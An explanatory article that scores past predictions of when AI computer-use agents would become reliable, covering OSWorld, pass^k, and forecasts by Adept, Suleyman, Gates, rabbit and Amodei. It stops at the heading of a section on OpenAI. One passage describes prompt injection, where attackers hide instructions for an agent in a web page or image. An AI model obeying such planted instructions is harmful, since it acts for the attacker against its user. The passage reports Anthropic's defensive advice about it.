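# Predicted dates for reliable AI computer use and how they fared

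## What reliable computer use means and how a prediction about it is scored

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer as a person does, by reading the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released the first widely available ones in late 2024 and early 2025. Lab leaders, forecasters, commentators and prediction markets had been giving dates for reliable agents since 2022, and many of those dates have now passed. Judging these predictions takes care because "AI can use a computer" might mean that an agent once booked a flight in a demonstration, or that a business can hand over its bookings without checking the work, which may come years later.

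### From screenshot to click

A user might type a request, in plain words, for an agent to turn every Saturday red in a spreadsheet calendar. The core of the agent is a language model, an AI system that has learned from huge amounts of text and, in this case, images. An ordinary program connects the model to the computer. It captures a picture of the screen and sends it to the model with the request. The model replies with an action, such as a left click 640 pixels from the left edge of the picture and 60 from the top. The program performs the click and sends back a new picture, so the model can work from the result. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting an action or the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

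Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the company's current developer documentation, lists 17 actions Claude can take, including several kinds of click, dragging, scrolling, typing, waiting and zooming in on small print. Claude can also send a short batch of actions at once, such as clicking on a search box, typing a phrase and taking a screenshot. The program runs a batch in order and stops at the first failure, because text typed after a missed click goes wherever the cursor is. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the same cycle, with steps named perception, reasoning and action, but its model also pauses for the user's confirmation at sensitive points such as entering login details.

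This design leads to some typical failures. The model has to name an exact point on the screenshot, and Anthropic called training Claude to count pixels accurately "critical" in *Developing a computer use model* (October 2024). The model also works from a series of screenshots, which Anthropic compared to a flipbook, so it misses a notification that appears and vanishes between two of them.

Software can also do the same chores without a screen. Many programs offer an application programming interface, or API, a set of commands that other programs can call. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of scheduling a one-hour meeting in Google Calendar. An agent with access to the API creates the meeting in a single call. An agent working through the graphical user interface (GUI), the windows and buttons that people use, has to open the calendar, find the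 day, fill in the fields and press the button. The API call is faster and fewer things can go wrong, but it exists only where a developer has provided it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes using the GUI as trading precise meaning for wider reach. An API call carries exact arguments, while the effect of a click depends on the window layout, on timing and on which window is active. But an agent that clicks can use old or proprietary software that has no API, which makes up much of the software offices use.

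In March 2025 Zhang and colleagues judged screen agents less ready for production than API agents in many settings. That gap has since narrowed. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) gave the same model either a screen or an API for four tasks, such as finding a way through a simulated building. The two versions scored within four points of each other, and the screen version scored higher on two of the four tasks. The tasks are odd and unlike office work, so the result is only suggestive. *GUI vs. CLI* more directly compares agents confined to the screen with agents that type commands into a terminal (the command-line interface, or CLI). The best screen agent fully completed 59.1% of tasks. The best command-line agent fully completed 48.2%, but this rose to 69.3% after the researchers expanded its set of ready-made skills. Which approach works better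 seems to depend a good deal on what tools already exist.

### OSWorld and its human baseline

Several forecasters have tied their dates to a single test, *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which sets 369 tasks on a real Linux desktop, running in a virtual machine that testers can reset after each attempt. The tasks use everyday programs: the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice suite, an email client, a media player, an image editor and a code editor. The agent needs one program for 268 of the tasks and several for the other 101. The researchers took many tasks from help forums, tutorials and how-to videos, and the agent starts with files already open. Thirty tasks are impossible, usually because the user has asked for a feature that does not exist, and the right answer is to declare them infeasible. The test's official page, XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, lets testers leave out eight tasks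 that depend on Google Drive, so some scores cover 361 tasks.

The red Saturdays task comes from this test. The instruction includes a partial calendar and the exact shade of red. When the agent finishes, a script inspects the state of the machine. For spreadsheets, the script usually opens the saved file and either compares it with a reference copy or checks particular properties, which for this task would be the cells' background colour.

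The script doesn't check how the agent completed the task. An agent can colour the Saturdays one at a time, select them all and colour them together, or skip the spreadsheet program and rewrite the file with a few lines of code. This is fair to unexpected solutions, but it also means that a high OSWorld score does not by itself prove that an agent can work well through a screen. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) documents coding agents solving many of the tasks through the command line. A forecast that an AI will "use a computer like a person" is therefore different from a forecast of an OSWorld score, even when one speaker makes both together.

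Scripts can also be wrong. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announces a repaired version of OSWorld, released in July 2025 after some 300 reported problems. Scores from before and after the repair are not strictly comparable. OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, is a separate, harder test with 108 long tasks.

Xie and colleagues also tested people. The testers were computer science students with basic software skills who had not seen the tasks or the programs before. They completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of just under two minutes, while the best agent at the time completed 12.24%. Forecasters and companies have quoted the students' score, rounded to 72.4%, as the human baseline ever since. It measures how well competent newcomers do short tasks in unfamiliar software, and somebody who works in LibreOffice every day would presumably do better. Scoring above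 the baseline is a real achievement for an agent, but an employer can learn little from it about whether the agent would do the same task correctly again tomorrow.

### Success rate and reliability

The success rate is the share of tasks that an agent completes, usually in one attempt each. Reliability is how consistently it completes the same task over repeated attempts, without serious mistakes. People usually show the gap between the two by multiplying the chances of getting each step right. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and a task takes 20 steps, all of which must go right, its chance of finishing is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36%. To finish 95% of such tasks, it would need to get about 99.7% of steps right. Zhang and colleagues make this point qualitatively, warning that errors compound over the many steps of a screen agent's work.

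Repetition has the same effect. If an agent completes a chore 90% of the time and runs it once a day for a five-day working week, the chance that all five runs succeed is 0.9^5, or 59%, so about four weeks in ten contain at least one failure.

This arithmetic is a useful warning but a poor forecast, because it assumes that one mistake ruins the task and that every task is equally hard.

Agents can often recover from a mistake, such as opening the wrong menu, because they get a new screenshot after each action or batch of actions. If the agent in the first example notices and repairs four mistakes out of five, its rate of fatal errors falls from 5% of steps to 1%, and it finishes 82% of 20-step tasks instead of 36%. Anthropic observed Claude correcting itself and retrying in 2024. But the company warns in its current documentation that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking,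 and it advises developers to instruct Claude to examine a screenshot after every step. Some mistakes also can't be undone, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

Tasks also differ greatly in how often an agent completes them. If an agent always completes 90 of 100 chores and never completes the other ten, its success rate is 90%. The share of chores it completes five times out of five is also 90%, well above the 59% that simple multiplication gives. OpenAI's early trials showed some of this unevenness. Its agent built a shopping list in a to-do app in ten attempts out of ten, and found a suitable townhouse on a property site in three out of ten. For a given average, unevenness between tasks can only raise the share that succeed every time, so simple multiplication gives a minimum. An office can leave ten chores that the agent is known to fail to its staff, but random failures in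 one run in ten are much harder to manage because somebody has to check every run.

The standard measure of repeated success is pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, introduced it. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

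pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. With nine successes in ten attempts, there are 252 ways to pick five attempts and 126 of them avoid the failure, so pass^5 is 50%. (Plugging the observed 90% into the simple power gives 59%, which on average overstates the true value.) An older and more flattering measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. For the same ten attempts pass@5 is 100%. It suits problems where a computer can check the answers and discard the bad ones. A customer with a wrong refund has no use for it.

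Real results fall between the two extremes. In the retail half of τ-bench, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of tasks in a single attempt and on about 25% in all eight attempts. If the attempts had been independent and the tasks equally hard, the second figure would have been 2%. Those agents called APIs, but *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on OSWorld. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 70% per run and completed 61% of tasks in all three runs, compared with the 35% expected under the same assumptions.

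Even pass^k leaves out the "costly mistakes" half of the definition, because it counts all failures equally. An agent that gets stuck and asks for help scores the same as one that deletes a folder. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues for a broader notion of reliability because an error that would only produce wrong text in a conversation can, in live software, lose a file, leak a secret or transfer money unintentionally.

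High reliability also takes many runs to demonstrate. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time will pass five runs in a row 77% of the time, so five clean runs are weak evidence of higher reliability. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails in fewer than 1% of runs takes about 300 runs without a failure. Three or five runs per task can be enough to reveal an unreliable agent, but they are too few to show that an agent is fit for work where a single mistake is serious.

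### Scoring a prediction

A verdict on a prediction needs four things: who spoke, what bar they set, what date they named, and what evidence settles it.

The speaker matters because a chief executive describing next year's product has knowledge, and an interest, that an outside forecaster lacks. The speaker's exact words matter too, since headlines tend to make them sound more definite. The bar causes most of the difficulty. "Agents will book flights" could refer to a product launch, a success rate or a pass^k, and the same agent may meet the first of these years before the last. The date may be a calendar date or a span such as "within a year", which runs from the day of the statement. The evidence has to match the bar. A launch can settle only a forecast about launches. For a forecast about scores, the score must come from the same version of the test and the same number of attempts. The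 agent's scaffold also matters, meaning the software around a model that gives it tools, memory or several attempts to choose from. Good forecasters fix all this in advance as resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether the forecast was right or wrong.

To illustrate how the verdicts work, suppose the bar is an agent on public sale that reaches a pass^5 of 95% on a published list of 100 office tasks, and the first such agent appears in June 2025.

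A founder who said in 2022 that reliable computer use would exist by the end of 2023 gave a date that was **too early**, because progress was slower than the founder expected. An economist who said in 2023 that no agent would manage it before 2030 gave a date that was **too late**, because an agent managed it sooner. A forecaster who said in 2022 that it would happen around September 2025 was **about right**. The acceptable error depends on how far ahead the speaker was looking, so a miss of three months is small for a forecast made three years ahead but large for one made four months ahead. An investor who said that agents would "really work" by 2025 made an **ill-posed** prediction. Nobody can score it, because the investor never said what would count as working, and anyone who picks a standard afterwards can pick the verdict too. A vague prediction can still be scored if every sensible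 reading of it leads to the same verdict.

Some forecasts need interpreting before they can be scored. When someone predicts a score for a given day, the prediction is too early if the actual score is lower and too late if it is higher, unless the two are close. When someone gives a spread of probabilities over dates, the median counts as the predicted date, because the forecaster thought the event as likely as not to have happened by then. A single probability is harder to fault. If an event doesn't happen, that counts little against a market that gave it 55%, but heavily against one that gave it 95%. "By 2027" can mean a best guess or an outer limit. If the event happens in 2024, the prediction is too late as a best guess but correct as an outer limit, and only the speaker's wording can show which was meant. A clear prediction stays open if its date is still ahead and no agent has yet met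 its threshold.

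## Predictions made before the first general product, 2022 to mid-2024

Four well-known predictions date from before any large lab sold a general computer-use agent. Two start-ups, Adept and rabbit, each made one while launching its own agent. The other two came from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, and Bill Gates, a co-founder of Microsoft. None of the four included a success rate, so scoring them means first working out what each speaker promised and by when.

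### Adept and ACT-1

Former OpenAI and Google researchers founded Adept in San Francisco in 2022. On 14 September that year they showed a model named ACT-1, short for Action Transformer. Adept's announcement, *ACT-1* (2022), equated general intelligence with the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer, and called the model a first step towards it. It predicted that, "a few years from now", "most interaction with computers will be done using natural language, not GUIs". It also predicted that beginners would become power users with no training, and that nobody would search a forum for how to do something in Salesforce, a program that companies use to manage their customers, because the model would do the work.

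ACT-1 itself was more modest. It ran through a Chrome extension and could click, type and scroll. The extension gave it a special rendering of the page, and it chose among the buttons and fields there, so it didn't have to find points on a screenshot as later screen agents did. This approach also limited it to the browser. In Adept's videos, ACT-1 followed a one-sentence request to complete a Salesforce task that would normally take ten or more clicks, worked in a spreadsheet and combined several tools. Adept sped up the videos for viewers and acknowledged that the model could get much faster and that there were things it could not do. The videos are good evidence that ACT-1 completed each task at least once, but they don't show how often it failed.

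Investors put $350 million into Adept in March 2023, at a reported valuation of $1 billion. In June 2024, Amazon hired the chief executive, David Luan, and four other co-founders, and licensed the company's technology, according to GeekWire. About 20 of roughly 100 staff stayed at Adept. The company said its original plan would have required spending too much attention on raising money to train models. MediaPost's *Amazon Hires Founders From Enterprise AI Startup To Support 'AGI' Team* quotes Adept's parting claims that it had "happy beta customers" and had automated jobs with up to dozens of steps. Those customers were still testing a beta version 21 months after the announcement, and they were businesses automating chores such as extracting information from documents.

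Luan's team at Amazon built Nova Act, a toolkit for making browser agents, which went on general sale in December 2025. When he left Amazon in February 2026, Luan claimed that Adept's technology and people "now drive computer-use efforts at every major lab", according to GeekWire. This claim is hard for outsiders to check, and the three Adept co-founders whose next jobs GeekWire traced had gone to Databricks and Meta. In July 2026 Amazon closed the San Francisco site it had originally built around the Adept staff, GeekWire reported.

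Adept's central prediction was too vague to judge clearly. People still operate computers mostly by clicking and tapping, so the prediction was too early if "a few years" meant three, which ended in September 2025, or four. It is still open if Adept meant five, which will end in September 2027. "Most interaction" is also ambiguous. One typed request can replace fifty clicks, so the answer may depend on whether one counts actions, minutes or finished jobs.

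### Suleyman's million-dollar test

Suleyman (2023), who was then running the chatbot start-up Inflection AI, proposed a successor to the Turing test in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*. A machine passes the original test if people chatting with it by text cannot tell that it is a machine. Suleyman thought that chatbots had almost passed already, and he wanted to measure what an AI could get done. In his version, an AI receives $100,000 and has to make $1 million "on a retail web platform in a few months". Fortune (2023) had described the steps a month earlier, based on Suleyman's forthcoming book. The AI thinks up a product, plans the business, finds a manufacturer and lists the item for sale. A person may approve some decisions, open the bank account and sign the contracts.

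On 14 July 2023, Mustafa Suleyman proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, and wrote that "something like this could be as little as two years away." The best language models could then outline a strategy and draft the advertising, and programs such as AutoGPT could string several tasks together. Suleyman acknowledged that AI still lacked a reliable memory and the ability to break a large goal into smaller ones and pursue them in order. He expected the AI to deal with banks and manufacturers partly through APIs, so it could in principle pass the test without much clicking.

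The test is imprecise. "Make $1 million" could mean sales or profit, and a shop can sell $1 million of goods at a loss. An agent could also pass by luck. If an agent had a 1% chance of finding a product that sells well enough, and a hundred copies of it each received $100,000, the chance that at least one would pass is 63%, for a total stake of $10 million. That figure is the agent's pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and it can be high even when the agent is too unreliable to trust with money. Failure is hard to interpret too, because few competent human shopkeepers multiply their money tenfold in a few months.

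No AI had publicly passed Suleyman's test by July 2025, so his date was too early if he meant it as a best guess. But "as little as two years" gives only the earliest date. A first pass in 2035 would fit equally well, which makes the prediction ill-posed as a claim about timing. Suleyman moved to Microsoft in 2024 and made a new forecast in 2026, but the date for that forecast has not yet arrived.

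### Gates's five years

In *AI is about to completely change how you use computers*, published on 9 November 2023, Bill Gates complained that people had to choose a different app for every task. "In the next five years, this will change completely," he wrote. He predicted that people would simply tell their device, in everyday language, what they wanted to do. The five years end in November 2028.

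Press reports made the claim stronger. Taylor (2023) applied Gates's five-year timeline to the assistant, under the headline *Bill Gates predicts everyone will have an AI-powered personal assistant*. Gates had written only that "anyone who's online will be able to have" an assistant "in the near future". That is a much weaker claim, since a product can be available to everybody but used by few. The headline is closer to Suleyman's prediction in an interview that September, which Taylor also reports, that everybody would have a personal AI assistant within five years.

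Gates distinguished agents from what he called bots, which work inside one app, act only when asked and keep no memory of the user. He considered most AI tools of 2023 bots, along with Clippy, the discontinued animated paperclip in Microsoft Office. An agent would work across apps, store information about its user and make suggestions unprompted, but the user would always make the final decision. If the user wanted a camera, the agent would read reviews and recommend a model, then place the order once the user had chosen.

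Gates acknowledged that nobody had worked out how to store an agent's information about its user, that agents had no standard way to communicate with one another, and that they cost too much and produced false information. He expected medical agents to arrive later than the rest because mistakes could kill. He had an interest in the outcome as a co-founder of Microsoft and an investor in Pix, a recommendation service that he mentioned approvingly in the essay.

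Gates's prediction, like Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 forecast for 2027, is still open. "Change completely" is vague, but the tasks in his essay can serve as a test. Gates wrote that a word processor in 2023 could not help with sending an email, sharing a selfie, analysing data, scheduling a party or buying cinema tickets. If one widely available agent can do all five on request by November 2028, without the user opening the apps, Gates was right in substance. He did not specify how often the agent has to succeed, and a user might reasonably go back to the app if the agent bought tickets for the wrong evening one time in ten.

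### The Rabbit r1

On 9 January 2024, two months after Gates's essay, rabbit, a start-up in Santa Monica, California, announced that it already had such a system. It planned to ship the system on the r1, a $199 handheld device with a small touchscreen, a camera and a push-to-talk button. Deliveries in the United States were to begin in late March. The company said the first 10,000 devices sold out in a day.

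The r1's selling point was software that rabbit called a "large action model", or LAM. In its launch statement, *introducing r1, a pocket companion that moves AI from words to action*, rabbit said the LAM learned by watching a person use an app and then repeated the process on rabbit's servers. Users would log in to their accounts through a web page and ask for what they wanted. The company said the LAM would need no APIs, would act "both reliably and quickly", and would keep working if an app's layout changed. It promised that the r1 could handle "most of one's digital errands", including booking travel and paying for groceries, and would work with "the most popular apps" from launch.

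This is the easiest of the four predictions to score, because the company tied it to a delivery date and used the word "reliably". At the beginning of May 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that the r1's LAM could perform four tasks involving outside services. That November, Fortune (2024) reported that critics had called the device clunky, "basically useless" and closer to a prototype than a finished product. The prediction was too early. Which apps count as the most popular is debatable, but four services do not cover most of anyone's errands.

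By November, rabbit had issued more than 20 updates, including a second version of the LAM that could attempt tasks on any website. It had also kept a smaller promise from January by releasing a feature for teaching the device new tasks. In one example, a tester showed it, click by click, how to draft a Twitter post, which Fortune thought might strike people as the most tedious possible way to do something. Even if the LAM only had to be able to attempt tasks on any website, rabbit missed its date by months. That ability does not show when, or whether, the LAM became reliable, since an agent can open any website and still fail on most of them.

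By 2026 the product had changed a good deal. The timeline in rabbit's *building in public* includes a plug-in controller for ordinary computers and a new operating system, OS3. In rabbit's description, users state an outcome and OS3 "works out the rest", which is very close to what Gates described. But OS3 works across "the models you choose", and an earlier update had added Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. So even if OS3 works well, much of its success may be due to other companies' models rather than the LAM of 2024.

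### The first OSWorld scores

In April 2024, around the time the first r1s reached customers, researchers gained a way to measure how well AI models used a computer. The best agent scored about 12% on OSWorld, against the students' 72%. Even that score overstated the agent's ability to use a computer, because the model behind it, OpenAI's GPT-4, never saw the screen. It worked from the accessibility tree, a text list of the items on the screen with their names and positions, of the sort that software for blind users relies on. When Xie and colleagues gave models only screenshots, which is closer to how people work and how later products would work, the best score was 5.80%.

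An agent that immediately declared every task infeasible would have beaten that score with 8.1%, because 30 of OSWorld's tasks are impossible.

The models had up to 15 actions per task, which the researchers judged enough for most tasks. Agents working from screenshots often clicked in the wrong place or repeated an action that had already failed. Unexpected windows could confuse them, and they knew little about the features of particular programs. Some of these problems looked fixable, since sharper screenshots and a longer record of earlier steps improved results, in some cases doubling them.

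The test did not include ACT-1 or rabbit's LAM, so the scores do not measure those systems directly. Most of the models tested were general-purpose and not trained specifically to operate a desktop. A specialised system might have done better on the sites it knew, but CogAgent, an open model designed to operate screens, scored only 1.11% from screenshots.

The students completed between 70% and 75% of each kind of task. GPT-4 completed about a quarter of the tasks in everyday programs such as the browser and the email client, but under 4% of those in the office programs. It completed 3% of the tasks that spanned several programs, and no model reached 8% on these. Adept had shown tasks of this kind on video, and Gates made them part of his definition of an agent.

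## Claude computer use and Anthropic's one-year forecast, October 2024 to November 2025

On 22 October 2024, six months after the first OSWorld scores, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a desktop computer. The following month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that a year later AI models would do this "very, very reliably". His forecast is easier to check than Adept's or Gates's because he mentioned a percentage and named another test on which AI had made the kind of progress he expected in computer use.

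### The October 2024 release

Anthropic announced computer use as a feature of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024). It was a public beta for developers, who had to supply the computer themselves, as Willison explained in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* (2024). Six companies had already tried the feature on tasks that took dozens and sometimes hundreds of steps. Replit was using it to check apps while its coding agent built them. Anthropic did not publish how often these tasks succeeded.

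Anthropic trained Claude on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and kept it off the internet for safety. The company's researchers were surprised by how quickly Claude became able to operate software it had not practised on.

Using only screenshots, Claude scored 14.9% on OSWorld, about twice the next-best system's 7.8%. The score rose to 22.0% after Anthropic improved the prompt and raised the limit from 15 to 50 actions per task, but the gains were uneven. Converted to whole tasks, the percentages in Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* show that Claude went from 9 to 21 of the 117 tasks in office programs, but only from 8 to 11 of the 101 tasks that span several programs. On the 24 tasks about the operating system itself, it fell from 13 to 10, though with so few tasks that may be chance. Because Anthropic changed the prompt and the limit together, the figures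 don't show how much the extra actions helped.

The addendum also has pass^k results for up to eight attempts on τ-bench, the customer-service test, but only average success rates for OSWorld. Anthropic therefore launched computer use without publishing any measure of whether Claude could repeat a desktop task it had completed once.

Anthropic called the feature "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and described Claude's score as "nowhere near human-level skill". It said that Claude struggled with scrolling, dragging and zooming, and encouraged developers to begin with low-risk tasks. While staff were recording one of the launch demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage. In another demonstration, it broke off from a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

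In one of the addendum's two worked examples, the user's request doesn't match the caption. The user asks for a coffee shop in Buenos Aires rated at least 4.5, but the caption describes Claude, "as instructed", saving cafés rated above 4.3. Anthropic may have printed the wrong request or the wrong caption. If the two belong together, Claude missed the user's requirement in an example Anthropic chose to show it working.

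Anthropic also warned of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page or image. An agent that is reliable on a clean test machine can therefore still be unsafe on the open web. Anthropic recommended running Claude on a separate virtual machine, limiting its access to sensitive data and websites, and keeping a person involved in sensitive tasks.

### Amodei's forecast

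Amodei made his forecast in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, November 2024). He recalled that earlier models could do the tasks in some benchmarks "6% of the time" and said Claude could now do them "14 or 22% of the time". He said Anthropic wanted to reach "the human level reliability of 80, 90%", and he guessed that "a year from now, the models can do this very, very reliably".

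The forecast's one-year period ended in November 2025, but its threshold for success is less clear. Amodei called a success rate "reliability", and his "human level" is higher than the students' 72.4%. He also gave the percentage as a goal and the date as a guess, in separate sentences, so "do this" could mean reaching 80% or just using a computer well.

Fridman seems to have taken the percentage as the standard. He immediately asked whether Anthropic could get to "the human level 90%" with its existing methods, and Amodei answered without correcting him. An 80% success rate on OSWorld is therefore a fair reading of the numerical part of the forecast, and "very, very reliably" is a second, stricter standard. Amodei was guessing, rather than promising, that Claude would meet either one.

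Amodei began by pointing out how little new training computer use had required. Claude had been able to analyse images since March 2024, so Anthropic only had to train it to answer screenshots with clicks and keystrokes. Amodei compared this to the saying that a rocket in low Earth orbit is halfway to anywhere, because escaping the Earth's gravity takes so much of the effort. He thought a strong pretrained model, one that has already learned from a huge body of general data, was "halfway to anywhere" in the same sense.

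The calculator and text editor examples support Amodei on this point, but they show that a model can start using computers with little training, not that it can get rid of its last errors as easily. He expected further progress because the same training techniques had kept working for code, images and voice, and he thought they would scale for computer use "as they have everywhere else". Earlier in the interview he had conceded that such reasoning is "nothing but inductive inference", and that models might stop improving for reasons nobody understands.

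In another podcast interview, *Dario Amodei* (February 2026), Dwarkesh Patel raised a related objection with Amodei. AI companies were by then spending heavily on practice environments to teach models to use Excel, PowerPoint and web browsers, which Patel suggested would be unnecessary if models learned as people do. Amodei replied that the practice was not meant to cover every program. He compared it to the training of early language models, which generalised poorly from a narrow collection of fiction and much better after training on text from across the internet. He accepted that models need far more data than people do, and called this a "genuine puzzle" that probably didn't matter. He may well be right as far as the forecast is concerned, since a company can reach a target by an expensive route. But the spending suggests that the second half of the journey took more work than the orbit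 comparison implied.

### The comparison with SWE-bench

Amodei based his one-year forecast on a comparison with SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source Python software. "We're on the same curve that we were on with SWE-bench," he said. In SWE-bench, the model gets a bug report and the program's code. It typically writes a short script that reproduces the bug, edits the code, and reruns the script until the bug appears to be fixed. The testers then run the project's own checks, which the model was not shown.

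Amodei said that the best score had gone from 3% to 50% in ten months, and that "in another year we'll probably be at 90%". Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fell somewhat short of that, scoring 80.9% in late November 2025 (Kanchwala, 2025, *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5*), which was still the best score at the end of the year. Amodei's optimism was not unusual. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the median participant in a forecasting survey had guessed 88%. Ninety per cent may also have been close to the highest score possible. Epoch AI cites analyses suggesting that 5% to 10% of the problems are flawed, and when it ran many models itself, 87% of the problems were solved by at least one model.

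The comparison is weaker at its starting point. The 50% was Claude's 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people had checked for errors. OpenAI didn't release that set until August 2024, so the 3% from the beginning of the year must come from an earlier version of the test. On the Verified set, the addendum gives 22.2% for Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic had released in March. A rise from 22% to 49% in seven and a half months is fast, but much slower than a rise from 3% to 50% in ten months.

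This makes a large difference to what "the same curve" predicts for computer use. The curve can be extended using odds, the ratio of successes to failures, whereas a straight line rising 47 points every ten months would take SWE-bench past 100% within another year. A score of 50% means odds of 1, and 90% means odds of 9. On Amodei's figures, the odds of success on SWE-bench grew about 32-fold in ten months, or about 65-fold in a year. A year of the same growth would take an OSWorld score of 14.9% to 92% and a score of 22.0% to 95%, which is roughly what he forecast.

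On the Verified set, the odds of success grew about sevenfold in a year. The same growth would raise the two OSWorld scores to about 55% and 66%. Claude actually scored 61.4% in September 2025 and 66.3% that November.

The close match is partly luck. The calculation fits a curve to two points chosen with hindsight, and OSWorld itself changed in July 2025. But it suggests that the idea that progress would follow the path of SWE-bench was better than the numbers Amodei used for it, and that he expected too much mainly because he took 3% as the starting point.

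There were also reasons to doubt that coding and computer use would improve at the same rate. A coding agent that runs a faulty program usually gets an exact error message in text, while a screen agent has to notice from a screenshot that the wrong menu is open. A coding agent can also undo a bad edit before anybody uses the program. Neither difference seems to have held back OSWorld scores much, perhaps because the tasks are short and run on a machine where mistakes harm nobody, but both matter more for work on real accounts.

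### OSWorld scores after a year

Claude's scores rose with almost every release, according to figures from VentureBeat, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Neural Intelligence's *Claude Opus 4.5* and TechFinitive's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets much better at office jobs*.

| Release | Model | OSWorld score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 14.9%, or 22.0% with 50 actions | Original |
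| February 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 28.0% | Original |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.2% | Original |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% | OSWorld-Verified |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3% | OSWorld-Verified |
| February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | OSWorld-Verified |

The 19-point jump between May and September 2025 is the hardest to interpret because OSWorld was repaired between the two releases. Anthropic notes that the repair changed the tasks, the grading and the software that runs the test. Some of the gain may come from these changes, but they can't account for the whole rise from 15% to 66%, since Claude had already reached 42% on the original version.

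Amodei spoke of "the models", so other companies' systems count too. The best system at the end of 2025 scored 72.6%, just above the students' 72.4%. Epoch AI first reported the system's score as 66.3% and later corrected it. If "human level" means the students' score, Amodei was off by less than two months, which is very good for a forecast made a year ahead.

But he predicted scores of 80% or 90%, and agents took longer to reach them than he expected. They had passed 80% by June 2026, about seven months after his date, which is a long delay for a twelve-month forecast. By August the best had reached 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results. Still, he made the forecast when the best published score from screenshots was 22%, and anyone who had expected OSWorld to stay hard for years would have been much further off.

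### Reliability after a year

An agent that scored 80% would still fail one task in five, which few people would call "very, very" reliable. The best evidence on this second standard comes from what Anthropic told its own customers.

Around August 2025, three months before Amodei's date, computer use was still in beta. Anthropic warned in its developer documentation at the time that Claude might get click coordinates wrong and might be less reliable in niche programs or when using several programs at once. It recommended the feature only in trusted environments and for work where speed was not critical, such as gathering background information or testing software. It suggested telling Claude to use keyboard shortcuts if it had trouble with drop-down menus and scroll bars. Improvements since the launch included a dedicated scrolling action and finer mouse control, which made Claude better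 at selecting spreadsheet cells.

Anthropic also advised developers to have a person confirm financial transactions and other decisions with real consequences, and still does. This advice alone is weak evidence of unreliability. A careful company might want a person to approve payments even if its agent almost never made a mistake, and prompt injection is a reason for caution even if the agent clicks accurately. The warnings about wrong coordinates and niche programs are stronger evidence because they concern errors in ordinary use.

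The situation was similar three months after the forecast date. When Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, it said that early users were seeing "human-level capability" in tasks such as navigating a complex spreadsheet or filling in a multi-step web form. This is the most favourable evidence for Amodei, since he had described such tasks to Fridman. But it is a company's summary of its users' impressions, without a failure rate, and Anthropic said in the same announcement that the model "certainly still lags behind the most skilled humans". The 61% that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured for three successes out of three also suggests that computer use was not yet reliable.

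That month, Patel asked Amodei when an AI would be able to learn a video editor's job as well as a person does after six months. Amodei answered that it would do the job through "general control of a computer screen", looking up earlier interviews, reading viewers' reactions and studying past edits. He called mastery of computer use "one of the things that's actually blocking deployment". He recalled that OSWorld scores had climbed from about 15% to between 65% and 70%, but said that "computer use has to pass a point of reliability".

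He did not say where that point lies, so nobody can use the remark to date the arrival of reliable computer use. It does show that the 2024 forecast was too early by this standard as well, though by an unknown margin. If models had been doing this very, very reliably in November 2025, their reliability would not have been holding back deployment in February 2026.

In the same interview, Amodei complained that people had misread another of his predictions, that AI would soon write 90% of the lines of code. He called that "a very weak criterion", far short of AI doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, which is far short of needing 90% fewer engineers. The same distinction applies to his forecast about computer use, because an agent can complete 90% of short test tasks long before it can do 90% of an office worker's tasks.

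Patel doubted that reliable clicking would be enough even then. He still hired people for jobs that involve no clicking, such as picking the best clips from a transcript. He said models did such work at about seven out of ten, and he could not coach them to improve over several months, as he could an employee. Amodei pointed to programming, where agents kept improving without learning on the job because they could read all of a project's code at the start. Patel replied that code is unusual because so much of what a newcomer needs to know is already written down. If he is right, SWE-bench could be a poor guide to how soon agents can take over the work people do with software, even if it is a fair guide to how fast they learn to operate it.

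## OpenAI Operator and the claim that 2025 would be the year of agents

Two months after Amodei's interview, OpenAI's leaders began making the broader claim that 2025 would be the year of agents. OpenAI launched two computer-use agents that year, Operator in January and ChatGPT agent in July, and has since withdrawn both. Agents that write software did much better, so whether the claim was right depends mostly on what counts as an agent.

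### What OpenAI's executives said

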